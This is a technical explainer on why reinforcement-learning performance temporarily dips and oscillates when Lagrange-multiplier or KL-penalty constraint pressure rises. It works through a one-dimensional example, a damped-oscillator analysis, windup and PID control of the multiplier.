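# Temporary capability loss when constraint pressure changes during training

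## Constraints, multipliers and what counts as a temporary collapse

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on something unwanted. For example, a robot should reach its goals without hitting too many obstacles, and a chatbot should help its users without giving too many harmful answers. Engineers often enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward and adjusting the penalty's weight during training. When the weight grows, the system can get worse at its task for a while and then recover.

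### Policies, costs and the constrained problem

A policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or, in a language model, to pieces of text. Its return, J(π), is the total reward it receives on average. Most formulations discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay.

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, which counts unwanted outcomes such as collisions. It also adds a cost limit d, the highest average cost allowed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the resulting problem as

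maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the policy's expected total cost.

Replacing the second score with a large negative reward for collisions can fail. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), explains that even with a penalty of −100 per collision, a policy may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. A separate limit on cost excludes policies that exceed it, whatever their return. One of the book's exercises compares a policy with return 90 and cost 12 to another with return 70 and cost 5, under a cost limit of 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first, but only the second is admissible. The limit applies to average cost, so single episodes can still exceed it.

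### The multiplier as a price

To solve the constrained problem with ordinary training methods, researchers turn it into an unconstrained one. They write the Lagrangian

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The policy tries to make this quantity large, while λ moves to make it small. If the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers the total. If the cost is below the limit, a smaller λ does.

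At a given multiplier λ, an extra unit of cost improves a policy's score only if it brings more than λ units of return. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the limit d affects which policy scores best only through its effect on λ.

Bista's book gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and can fly to a crowded area at high power, hover where it is, or head for its charger. Relative to the drone's usual behaviour, these options change expected reward by +5.2, +2.8 and +0.7, and expected cost by +1.4, +0.2 and −0.5. Bista sets the multiplier λ at 4, which gives net scores (reward minus λ times cost) of −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7. Flying to the crowded area scores highest when λ is below 2, hovering when it is between 2 and 3, and charging when it is above 3. If λ rises too far, it therefore favours a drone that serves almost nobody, and lowering it again restores the useful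 behaviour.

The basic rule for moving the price is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.01, a cost ten units over the limit adds 0.1 to λ at each update, and a cost five units under it subtracts 0.05. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the policy for causing harm. Training that updates the policy and the multiplier together in this way is called a primal-dual method. Because λ accumulates past violations, it tends to lag behind the policy, and the two can swing around their targets.

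This scheme does not force the policy to stay within the limit at every step. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods approach the limit over time and do not strictly enforce it.

### Language models and the KL penalty

A related penalty appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the method. People picked the best of four continuations of a text. A second network, the reward model, learned to give the picked texts high scores, and the language model was then trained to write texts that scored highly. When the task was to continue text in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's output to the original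 model's 86% of the time.

That work, and much of what follows, uses the training algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, but it clips the objective so that moving a probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its previous value brings no further gain.

Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the reward model's score r alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, their reward was

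R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the one training starts from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful and preserves some variety in the answers. In the style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to assess.

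The coefficient β plays the same role as λ, with the KL divergence as the penalized quantity. But a constant β sets no limit on the divergence and penalizes every departure from the reference policy, even small, harmless ones. β is more like λ when a controller adjusts it to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

### What counts as a dip

Constraint pressure is how strongly the constraint pulls the policy away from what reward alone would favour. A dip is a fall in return that coincides with a rise in this pressure and later reverses, while the task stays the same.

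The return before a collapse may have depended on violating the cost limit, so it can be the wrong baseline for measuring recovery. Spoor and colleagues found that runs with an adaptive multiplier first increase reward and only later bring cost back towards the limit. Suppose a policy earns 100 while violating its limit, drops to 60 as the multiplier λ rises, and settles at 85 with the limit met. The temporary loss is the 25 points between 60 and 85, because the other 15 depended on violating the limit.

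"Temporary capability loss" describes this pattern but is not an established term. The nearest established term is the "stability gap", which *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) introduced for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. When a new task begins, accuracy on the earlier ones drops sharply and then partly recovers. Researchers had missed this because they usually tested only at the end of each task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the same effect "transient collapse" and reduces the drop by phasing in new examples gradually.

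Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the gap in reinforcement learning too. They trained four algorithms on simple balancing problems, adding tasks that differed only in how the system's observations were encoded. Although training on the old tasks continued throughout, all four algorithms lost a large part of their old-task return after at least one switch, then regained some or all of it. For two of the four, policies on the straight line between the network's parameters before and after a new task kept a high return on the first task, so training missed good intermediate policies that existed.

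That is a useful precedent, but the trigger was a new task. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) attributes a similar V-shaped curve in language models to the pull towards new material at first outweighing the pull that preserves old skills. In its account, the balance returns as old performance suffers. A jump in λ also changes the balance between two pulls, so it could plausibly cause dips in a similar way, but experiments on task switches cannot establish this.

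Return is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a low score can mean either that the model has lost a skill or that it has stopped expressing the skill in a form the scorer accepts. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small language models whose reward fell suddenly as they learned to call software tools. The models had begun to mix up the markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text, and the paper concludes that the collapse did not mainly reflect a loss of underlying ability.

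### Patterns that resemble a dip

A binding constraint usually causes a lasting loss of return. Spoor and colleagues measured this loss by training policies at many fixed values of λ on four simulated navigation tasks. Once λ passed the value at which cost met its limit, the final return fell further. The same trade-off appears in language-model training. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), looser limits on harmfulness gave higher helpfulness scores. A lower return at the end of a constrained run is therefore not a sign that something went wrong during training.

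A rising multiplier does not guarantee a fall in capability either. In *Adaptive Shot Allocation for Recursive QAOA via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learned to use fewer repeated runs of a quantum circuit, and its success rate stayed near 95% as the multiplier rose from 2.0 to about 3.1. This is a weak counterexample because success was the constrained quantity, and the return could have dipped unnoticed. Still, the best saved policy cut the number of runs by 36.1%.

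Permanent collapse can begin just as a dip does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small reasoning model with a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty on the length of wrong ones. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps and the model's reasoning had also shrunk below a threshold, such as 500 tokens (word fragments). The lightest length penalty gave this course on a mathematics test:

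| Training step | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89.2% | 4,666 |
| 400 | 87.8% | 2,879 |
| 600 | 76.0% | 1,598 |
| 800 | 65.4% | 1,005 |
| 1,000 | 62.4% | 881 |
| 1,200 | 65.8% | 901 |

The last row shows a rebound of only 3.4 points after a loss of almost 27. Training stopped there, so strictly speaking this could still be a very long dip. A criterion based only on depth and duration puts long dips and permanent collapses in the same class, and only the later course of the run can separate them. There can still be good reason to expect no recovery, for example when the model has lost its alternatives. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trace late collapses in language-model training to distinct ways of reasoning becoming increasingly hard to reach.

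Returns in reinforcement learning fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so ordinary noise can be mistaken for a temporary collapse. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure routine variation by taking the differences between successive evaluations, which removes the long-term trend, and computing the spread of those differences within a sliding window. For sudden falls, they average the worst of the differences. For slower losses, they use the drawdown, which is the gap between the current return and the highest return so far. A credible dip should be well outside the routine spread and should coincide with the rise in pressure across repeated runs.

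The last look-alike is over-optimisation of a flawed reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Bista reports work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which hard optimisation against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a better one. The score used in training can keep rising while real quality falls, and a stronger KL penalty is a remedy, not the cause. Conversely, if β rises and the reward model's score drops, the policy may have stopped using some exploits, and its answers may have improved. To call that drop a dip, an evaluator needs a measure of quality that the policy was not trained on.

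### Where the change in pressure comes from

The policy update follows the gradient ∇J − λ∇J_C, where ∇J points toward higher return and ∇J_C toward higher cost. Pressure can therefore change because λ changes or because the policy reaches a region where the two gradients relate to each other differently.

The most familiar case is an adapting multiplier. In the preference-training experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, the multiplier λ first rose because the model's cost exceeded the limit, then fell once the cost dropped below it. The update rule made both changes automatically.

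A designer can also change the settings by hand, and the effect depends on which setting changes. Raising β or λ alters the policy's objective at once. Tightening d doesn't change how the objective ranks policies until λ adjusts, so any loss of return should arrive later and more gradually. Spoor and colleagues held their cost limit at 25, and Ziegler and colleagues used either a constant β or a rule for adjusting it, so neither set of experiments shows the effect of a manual change during a run.

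Finally, the policy can move until a fixed limit starts to bind. An untrained robot that barely moves has few collisions, but as it learns to travel fast, its collisions rise towards the limit. Stooke and colleagues note more generally that learning to earn reward changes the upward pressure on cost, so even a multiplier that starts at its ideal value may not stay there. The KL penalty behaves similarly when β is held constant. If training starts from the reference policy, the divergence and the penalty are both zero until the policy moves away.

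These causes can follow one another within a single run, as when the robot speeds up, its cost crosses the limit, and λ begins to climb. A plot of return alone cannot show which of them made performance fall, so an evaluator also needs the cost, the limit and the penalty weight recorded at the same steps.

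## Why performance swings when the multiplier grows

The multiplier rises after a violation, but the policy takes time to respond. Meanwhile, the violation continues and the multiplier keeps rising. By the time cost is back at its limit, the penalty is larger than the limit requires, so the policy keeps reducing cost and loses return it could have kept. Once cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and return recovers, but sometimes cost rises above the limit again.

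### A worked example

Suppose a single number x describes the policy, such as how fast a robot drives. Its score is −½(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2, and the limit is x ≤ 1. The best permitted policy is x = 1, with a score of −0.5. Subtracting the penalty λ(x − 1) from the score and following the gradient gives two rules:

x' = 2 − x − λ

λ' = α(x − 1)

The prime marks a rate of change over training time, and α sets how fast the multiplier changes compared with the policy. If the policy's learning rate is 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates. Both rates are zero only at x = 1 and λ = 1, so a multiplier of 1 keeps the policy exactly at the limit once it is there.

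Let the run start at x = 2 and λ = 0, as if an engineer had switched on a limit for a robot trained without one. With α = 4, the run goes like this:

| Time | x | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.50 |
| 1.62 | 0.56 | 1.44 | −1.04 |
| 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3.24 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| 4.19 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 4.87 | 0.91 | 1.09 | −0.59 |

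The score first falls by 1.04. The limit causes a permanent loss of 0.50, and the other 0.54 is temporary. The policy then rebounds to x = 1.20, which is over the limit again, so its score of −0.32 there is also temporary.

### The oscillator behind the swings

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained this behaviour by treating the two updates as a mechanical system. They considered the problem of minimising a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x can have many components. For a constrained policy, f is the negative of the return and g is the cost minus its limit. With a speed α for the multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues added to the original equations, the updates are

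x' = −∇f − λ∇g

λ' = αg

The derivation differentiates the first equation with respect to time. As x moves, ∇f changes at the rate ∇²f x', where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The term λ∇g changes both because x moves and because λ does. Together these give

x'' = −∇²f x' − λ∇²g x' − λ'∇g

Replacing λ' with αg and collecting terms leaves

x'' + A x' + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

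This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls x towards the points where g = 0 and pulls harder the further away x is. The middle term is the friction, and A is called the damping matrix. In the worked example, f has a curvature of 1 and g is a straight line with no curvature, so A = 1 and the equation becomes

x'' + x' + α(x − 1) = 0

(The multiplier's floor at zero could interrupt this motion, but with α = 4 the multiplier never falls back that far.)

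Trying solutions of the form e^(rt) gives r² + r + α = 0, and so r = (−1 ± √(1 − 4α))/2. If α is above 0.25, the square root is of a negative number and x oscillates. At α = 0.25 the two roots coincide. Engineers call this critical damping, the boundary between swinging and approaching without a swing. The solution is then

x = 1 + (1 + t/2)e^(−t/2)

which never falls below 1, so the score slides from 0 to −0.5 without a dip.

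A slow multiplier allows more total violation, measured as the excess over the limit added up over time. For λ to rise from 0 to 1, this total must reach 1/α, which is 4 when α = 0.25. When α = 4, all the periods above the limit add up to only about 0.81. Removing the dip in this example therefore means accepting about five times as much violation.

Above α = 0.25, the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2) whatever the value of α, so a faster multiplier doesn't change how long they take to die away. It does make them deeper and more frequent when they start from an existing violation.

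α has a different effect if the run starts within the limit. Suppose x starts at 0, as it might for a robot that has barely learned to move. The multiplier stays at zero until x passes 1, then starts to rise. The table compares the two starting points.

| α | Lowest score, starting at x = 2 | Highest x, starting at x = 0 | Lowest score after reaching the limit, starting at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
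| 0.25 | −0.50 (no dip) | 1.74 | −0.50 (no dip) |
| 1 | −0.68 | 1.55 | −0.59 |
| 4 | −1.04 | 1.36 | −0.67 |
| 16 | −1.40 | 1.21 | −0.65 |

A fast multiplier starts correcting a policy when it has only just crossed the limit, so the violation and the correction both stay small. If the policy is already far over the limit, the same multiplier produces a much larger correction. The first case may explain why a faster multiplier reduced cost swings in the robot tasks of Stooke and colleagues, where the policies learned from scratch. The faster multiplier also lowered the policies' returns, which this small model does not predict.

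### Where the damping comes from

Platt and Barr add up the system's energy, which with a general α is

E = ½|x'|² + ½αg²

The total energy is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring, and its rate of change is −x'ᵀA x'. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the energy falls as long as x moves. A policy that stays within bounds then settles at a point that satisfies the constraint.

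Damping comes from the curvature of the return and the λ-weighted curvature of the cost. A return with a sharp peak near the solution damps the swings well, but a flat or steadily rising one does not. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, the method searched for a short tour by shrinking an elastic loop that had to pass through every city on a map. The objective was quadratic and the constraints were piecewise linear, so the damping was positive throughout and the loop settled. In another, a decoder had to turn a noisy signal into a grid of on-off values. Its objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without damping. Adding a penalty of (c/2)g² supplied the damping, and values of c from 0.02 to 2.0 all worked.

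The swings also occur in hardware that involves no learning. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes an electronic version of the method, in which voltages represent x. When the researchers increased the constraint forces, the voltages overshot their target and oscillated around it in shrinking swings.

A neural network's return is not a concave function of its parameters, so A may not be positive definite. Friction can then be weak in some directions and negative in others, where swings would grow. The oscillator is therefore a good explanation of why constrained training swings, but it can't predict how deep or long a dip will be in a large model.

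### Why the multiplier is late

The multiplier λ rises as long as the violation is positive, so it peaks when the violation reaches zero. In the worked example, λ is 2.25 when x first returns to the limit, more than twice the value needed to keep x there. The policy then overshoots because λ doesn't start to fall until the violation is negative.

If the violation follows a steady cosine wave, its running total follows a sine wave, which peaks a quarter of a cycle later. Friction lengthens the delay a little. In the example, the violation peaks at time 0 and λ peaks at time 0.94, 29% of the way through the 3.24-unit cycle. Control engineers call a correction based on the running total of past errors "integral control". Stooke and colleagues recognised its quarter-cycle lag in the cost and multiplier curves of a simulated robot.

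The score reaches its lowest point later still, at time 1.62, when λ has already dropped from 2.25 to 1.44. The earlier rise in λ caused the dip, so someone who looks only at how the multiplier is moving at the low point would miss the cause.

Recent work gives the same explanation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes oscillations and frequent violations to this lag and to sensitivity to the controller's settings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a multiplier that alternates between penalising too little and too much, so that violations alternate with needless caution.

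### Swings without damping

Without curvature in the score, nothing damps the oscillation in the example. Let the score be x, with the same limit x ≤ 1 and α = 1. The rules become x' = 1 − λ and λ' = x − 1, and the pair (x, λ) circles the solution (1, 1) at a constant distance forever.

Real training takes finite steps, which makes the problem worse. In a simultaneous update, the algorithm computes both changes from the same old values. Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside.

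Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, work through the general case to motivate a new training method for language models. Their example uses a bilinear objective, meaning one that is linear in each of two vectors, with a matrix with singular values σ connecting them. Here α is the step size of both updates. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by the magnitude of the eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, which is √(1 + α²σ²) and always above 1. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but this compounds to about 37% per full turn around the solution and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

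The spiral can grow that large only if the multiplier can take any value. For a limit such as x ≤ 1, λ cannot fall below zero, which cuts the spiral short once per turn and leaves a cycle of limited size that never dies away.

#### Alternating updates

An alternating update changes one quantity, then uses its new value to change the other. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that, for the simplest bilinear problem, simultaneous updates diverge while alternating updates stay bounded. The alternating updates still do not reach the solution, but they circle it instead of spiraling away.

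*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends this to many dimensions, where the swings stay bounded for step sizes up to about 2/σ, with σ the largest singular value. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that alternation also speeds up convergence in some problems with bounded variables, but the result applies to the average over all steps.

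Alternating between multiplier and policy updates adds almost no computation to constrained training. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) points out that an algorithm can measure the objective and the constraint once, update the multiplier, and then use the new multiplier to weight the gradients for the policy.

#### Adding curvature back

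Curvature and alternating updates damp the swings better together than either does alone. In the first example, where the score is curved, a simultaneous update with step size h multiplies the squared size of the swings by 1 − h + αh² as long as x oscillates. An alternating update multiplies it by 1 − h. With α = 4 and h = 0.3, the factors are 1.06 and 0.70, so the swings grow by about 3% per step under simultaneous updates and shrink by about 16% under alternating ones. Simultaneous updates settle only if h is below 1/α, so a fast multiplier requires small steps.

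The 2021 analysis of alternating updates proves a general version of this. A Lagrangian is always linear in λ, so any curvature must come from the policy's side. That curvature is enough for both kinds of update to converge from a nearby starting point if the steps are small and the policy can influence each constraint independently. Alternation allows larger steps. The same researchers also trained image generators, and alternating updates still took fewer steps even though the generators' objectives do not meet the theory's assumptions.

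Li and colleagues note that in language-model training, the KL penalty gives the objective curvature when the policy is viewed as a table of probabilities. Their bilinear example shows that there is no general guarantee for the final policy, but it lacks this curvature, so it does not show that training with a KL penalty must spiral outwards. In practice, the algorithm changes a network's parameters, and the objective may not have the same helpful curvature as a function of those parameters.

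### What the small model leaves out

#### Violation that builds up

In the worked example, the policy responds to λ immediately. A real policy may first have to discover how to reduce its cost, and λ keeps rising in the meantime. If x stays at 2 for one unit of time before it can move, and α = 4, then λ reaches 4 before the policy begins to respond. With the same limit and update rule, the score then falls to −2.53, compared with −1.04 without the delay.

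Sohrabi and colleagues point out that the multiplier depends on the whole course of training, so a long period of violation leaves it large. If the limit is impossible to meet, the multiplier grows without end. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring x = 0 and x = 1 at once. Their method settles on a compromise for x, while the multipliers diverge to plus and minus infinity. A limit that a policy cannot yet meet should also make the multiplier grow until the policy can meet it.

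Control engineers call this kind of accumulation windup. It typically occurs when the running total of errors keeps growing even though the control it drives can't move any further. *SPPID* (2026) describes the case of a policy well within its limit. The correct multiplier is zero, but a running total without a floor keeps falling below zero, and a later violation would have to cancel that entire deficit before any penalty appeared. The paper's remedy feeds the difference between the total and the actual multiplier back into the total, which returns it to zero.

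The max(0, ·) in the basic rule prevents windup below zero but not above it. Many implementations cap the multiplier λ, but if a separate running total keeps growing past the cap, the penalty stays at its maximum long after the cost has come down. *BCPPO* (2026) freezes the total whenever a further change would push the multiplier above its cap or below zero. *BCPPO* proves that the total cannot grow while frozen, but states that this does not prove that training converges.

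#### Larger steps

The policy's gradient is ∇J − λ∇J_C, so a larger multiplier λ makes the cost term larger. With a fixed learning rate, the policy moves further at each update. Stooke and colleagues warn that this can destabilise learning, and divide the whole gradient by 1 + λ to prevent it.

The worked example doesn't show one part of the problem because its constraint is linear. Suppose the limit were x² ≤ 1 instead. For a fixed λ, the penalised objective has a curvature of 1 + 2λ. Gradient steps of size h overshoot by more each time if h times the curvature is above 2. With h = 0.1, that happens once λ passes 9.5. A step size that worked during unconstrained training can therefore fail when the multiplier grows, even if the multiplier then stays constant. In continuous time, the same curvature would add damping, so the instability comes entirely from the finite steps.

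PPO's clipping probably softens this effect but does not remove it, since it puts no hard limit on how far the parameters move.

#### Outdated value estimates

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from each state. The algorithm raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the prediction. If the critic predicts "reward minus λ times cost", its predictions become wrong whenever λ changes. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that the policy's value then changes even though its behaviour has not.

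If a policy can expect a future reward of 50 and a future cost of 20 from some state, that state's mixed value (reward minus λ times cost) is 30 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 2. Just after λ doubles, the critic still predicts 30, so ordinary actions look 20 points worse than expected. If the error is the same for every action in a state, it mainly adds noise to the update. The error does more harm when the algorithm uses the critic's predictions for later states to judge earlier actions, because those predictions can be wrong by different amounts.

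Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate critics for reward and cost and combining their predictions using the current λ. In the example, the combined prediction becomes 50 − 2 × 20 = 10 as soon as λ changes. Separate critics still need time to adjust when the policy itself changes, and a sharp rise in λ makes the policy change quickly.

Inaccurate value estimates can also distort the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small language model to continue conversations and found that early value estimates were inaccurate enough to make satisfied constraints look violated, and the reverse. The multipliers then weighted the rewards wrongly and slowed learning. The researchers got better results by using the rewards the model actually earned over the rest of each episode instead of the estimates.

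#### Noisy and late measurements

An algorithm estimates average cost from a limited number of episodes and must wait for them to finish. Even a short delay can cancel the damping, so a multiplier that is stable in theory can be unstable in practice. If the multiplier in the worked example responds to the violation as it was 0.26 time units earlier, about a twelfth of a cycle, the swings at α = 4 no longer shrink. With a longer delay, they grow until the floor at zero limits them. For the slow multiplier with α = 0.25, the swings stop shrinking only when the delay reaches about 5.5 units.

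Reducing noise in the constraint measurements often delays the multiplier updates. In an experiment on fairness between demographic groups, Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers only once per pass through the training data so that they could measure the constraints on the full training set. The measurements were exact, but the multipliers could not respond to changes during a pass.

Noisy cost estimates can also keep λ above zero on average, even when the policy easily satisfies the constraint. Random overestimates push λ up, but equally large underestimates have no effect once λ is at zero. The resulting penalty sacrifices some return for no benefit. If a method instead resets λ to zero once the constraint appears satisfied, one misleading measurement can remove a penalty that the policy still needs, as Sohrabi and colleagues explain.

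Momentum can add another delay because it carries part of earlier updates into the next one. It often speeds up network training, but Moskovitz and colleagues found that it made the multipliers "sticky", so that they stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints. The researchers therefore used little or no momentum.

#### Many multipliers

Some methods limit cost in every state and train a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. The 2026 paper on multiplier networks finds that this makes the swings worse. Raising the penalty near a hazard also raises it in safe states that the network represents similarly. When the policy moves to other states, further training can erase the network's learned penalty for states that are still dangerous. The average multiplier could stay steady while penalties in individual states rise and fall.

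### Dips that do not recover

In the worked example, every dip ends because the pull back towards a high score gets stronger the further x falls. For a policy that samples its actions from learned probabilities, the pull can instead get weaker as performance falls, so a dip may not end.

Suppose a policy chooses between an idle action and a productive one that earns 1 more point of reward. Let p be the probability of the productive action, controlled by a parameter z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the usual way for a network to produce probabilities. The gradient of the return with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to zero.

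Suppose a high multiplier pushes p down, and the penalty is then removed completely. If p had fallen to 0.1, following the exact gradient brings it back to 0.5 in about 13 units of time. If it had fallen to 0.001, the return takes about 1,013 units. Training with samples can be even slower. At p = 0.001, a batch of 500 actions has a 61% chance of containing no productive action, and such a batch provides no direct evidence that the action earns reward. The policy would eventually recover, but a training run of normal length could end first.

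This calculation covers a two-action problem, and real algorithms often include a bonus for randomness that keeps p away from zero. Still, the mechanism matches a problem reported in practice. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) studies policies that learn from recorded data and then continue training by trial and error. According to the paper, too large a multiplier stops such a policy from exploring high-reward actions, and a badly chosen starting value can make training stagnate. In its comparison, a poor starting value led to large violations and slower convergence. This is more direct evidence for slow recovery than for permanent loss.

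The late collapses that Huang, Xu and Li studied in language models may involve the same loss of alternatives on a larger scale. They do not link those collapses to a rising multiplier, so the connection is an inference.

The clearest measurement of incomplete recovery comes from image classification networks that Sohrabi and colleagues trained with a limit on the share of connections in use. When the limit was 30% for the whole network, the standard multiplier update pushed the share well below that, and the networks regained only some of the lost capacity as training continued. When each layer had its own 30% limit, the layers ended 5 to 28 percentage points below it. Test accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 86.2% for networks trained with a better-damped multiplier, so the overshoot lowered accuracy by about two points more than the limit required. However, these networks lost capacity because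 training switched off connections, and a policy in reinforcement learning usually keeps all its connections.

Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training on changing targets. Researchers usually demonstrate it by changing the task or the data. A swinging multiplier also changes what the network has to learn, so repeated swings could plausibly have the same effect. This too is an inference, and hundreds of swings seem more likely to cause the loss than a single one.

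An experiment could help separate these explanations. A researcher would take the checkpoint from the bottom of a dip, fix λ at the value it eventually reached, and resume training twice. One run would use ordinary sampling, and the other would also receive examples of the lost behaviour. If only the second run recovered, the policy had stopped sampling the right actions. If neither run recovered but a freshly initialised network learned the same task from the same examples, loss of plasticity would be the more likely cause.

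## PID control of the multiplier

Under the basic update, the multiplier keeps rising until the policy is back at its limit, which is too late to prevent overshoot. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues addressed this with a method from control engineering that makes the penalty also depend on the current violation and on how fast the cost is changing. Sohrabi and colleagues built their own controller on this method, and *CSPO* (2026) still describes it among its comparison methods.

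PID control combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. A car's cruise control can set the throttle according to how far the speed is from its target (proportional), how much that gap has added up over time (integral) and how fast the speed is changing (derivative). In constrained training, the cost limit corresponds to the target speed and the multiplier λ corresponds to the throttle.

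### The usual update as integral control

The basic rule sets λ by integral control, and Stooke and colleagues call its step size K_I instead of η. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the continuous version, ignoring the floor at zero and writing g for the cost minus its limit:

λ(t) = λ(0) + K_I ∫g dt.

A policy 50 units over its limit therefore gets the same penalty as one 50 units under it, if their accumulated violations are equal. Full PID control removes this blindness by adding two terms:

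λ(t) = λ(0) + K_I ∫g dt + K_P g + K_D g'.

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. The integral term is necessary because g and g' are both zero when the policy rests at its limit, so only the integral can supply the penalty that keeps it there. In the worked example, a purely proportional penalty of 3(x − 1) would let the policy settle at x = 1.25, permanently over the limit.

### The algorithm line by line

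The algorithm starts with a running total I = 0 and a previous cost J_prev = 0. At each update it receives a new estimate of the cost J_C and computes:

1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

Line 1 measures the violation, which is negative if the policy is within its limit. Line 2 measures how much the cost has risen since the last update, and counts any fall as zero. Line 3 adds the violation to the running total and keeps the total from going below zero, so that a long period of low cost can't offset later violations. Line 4 combines the three terms and keeps the penalty from turning into a reward for cost. Line 5 stores the cost for the next comparison. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

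Suppose the limit is 25, the previous cost was 15 and the running total is zero. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.2, which are chosen only for easy arithmetic, five updates could go like this:

| Cost | Δ | ∂ | I | λ | λ from the integral term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.55 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 28 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
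| 22 | −3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The PID penalty is positive at a cost of 20, before any violation, and it peaks while the cost is still rising. The integral term peaks two updates later, when the cost is falling. At the end, λ is zero even though the running total is 15, because the negative proportional term outweighs it.

The fourth row shows why the derivative term is one-sided. If line 2 allowed negative values, ∂ would be −7 in that row, and λ would drop to zero while the cost was still three units over the limit. The one-sided term raises λ when the cost increases and has no effect when it decreases.

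The training loop collects experience with the current policy, estimates its cost, computes λ and then updates the policy using the new λ. It therefore alternates between updating λ and updating the policy, which has stability advantages.

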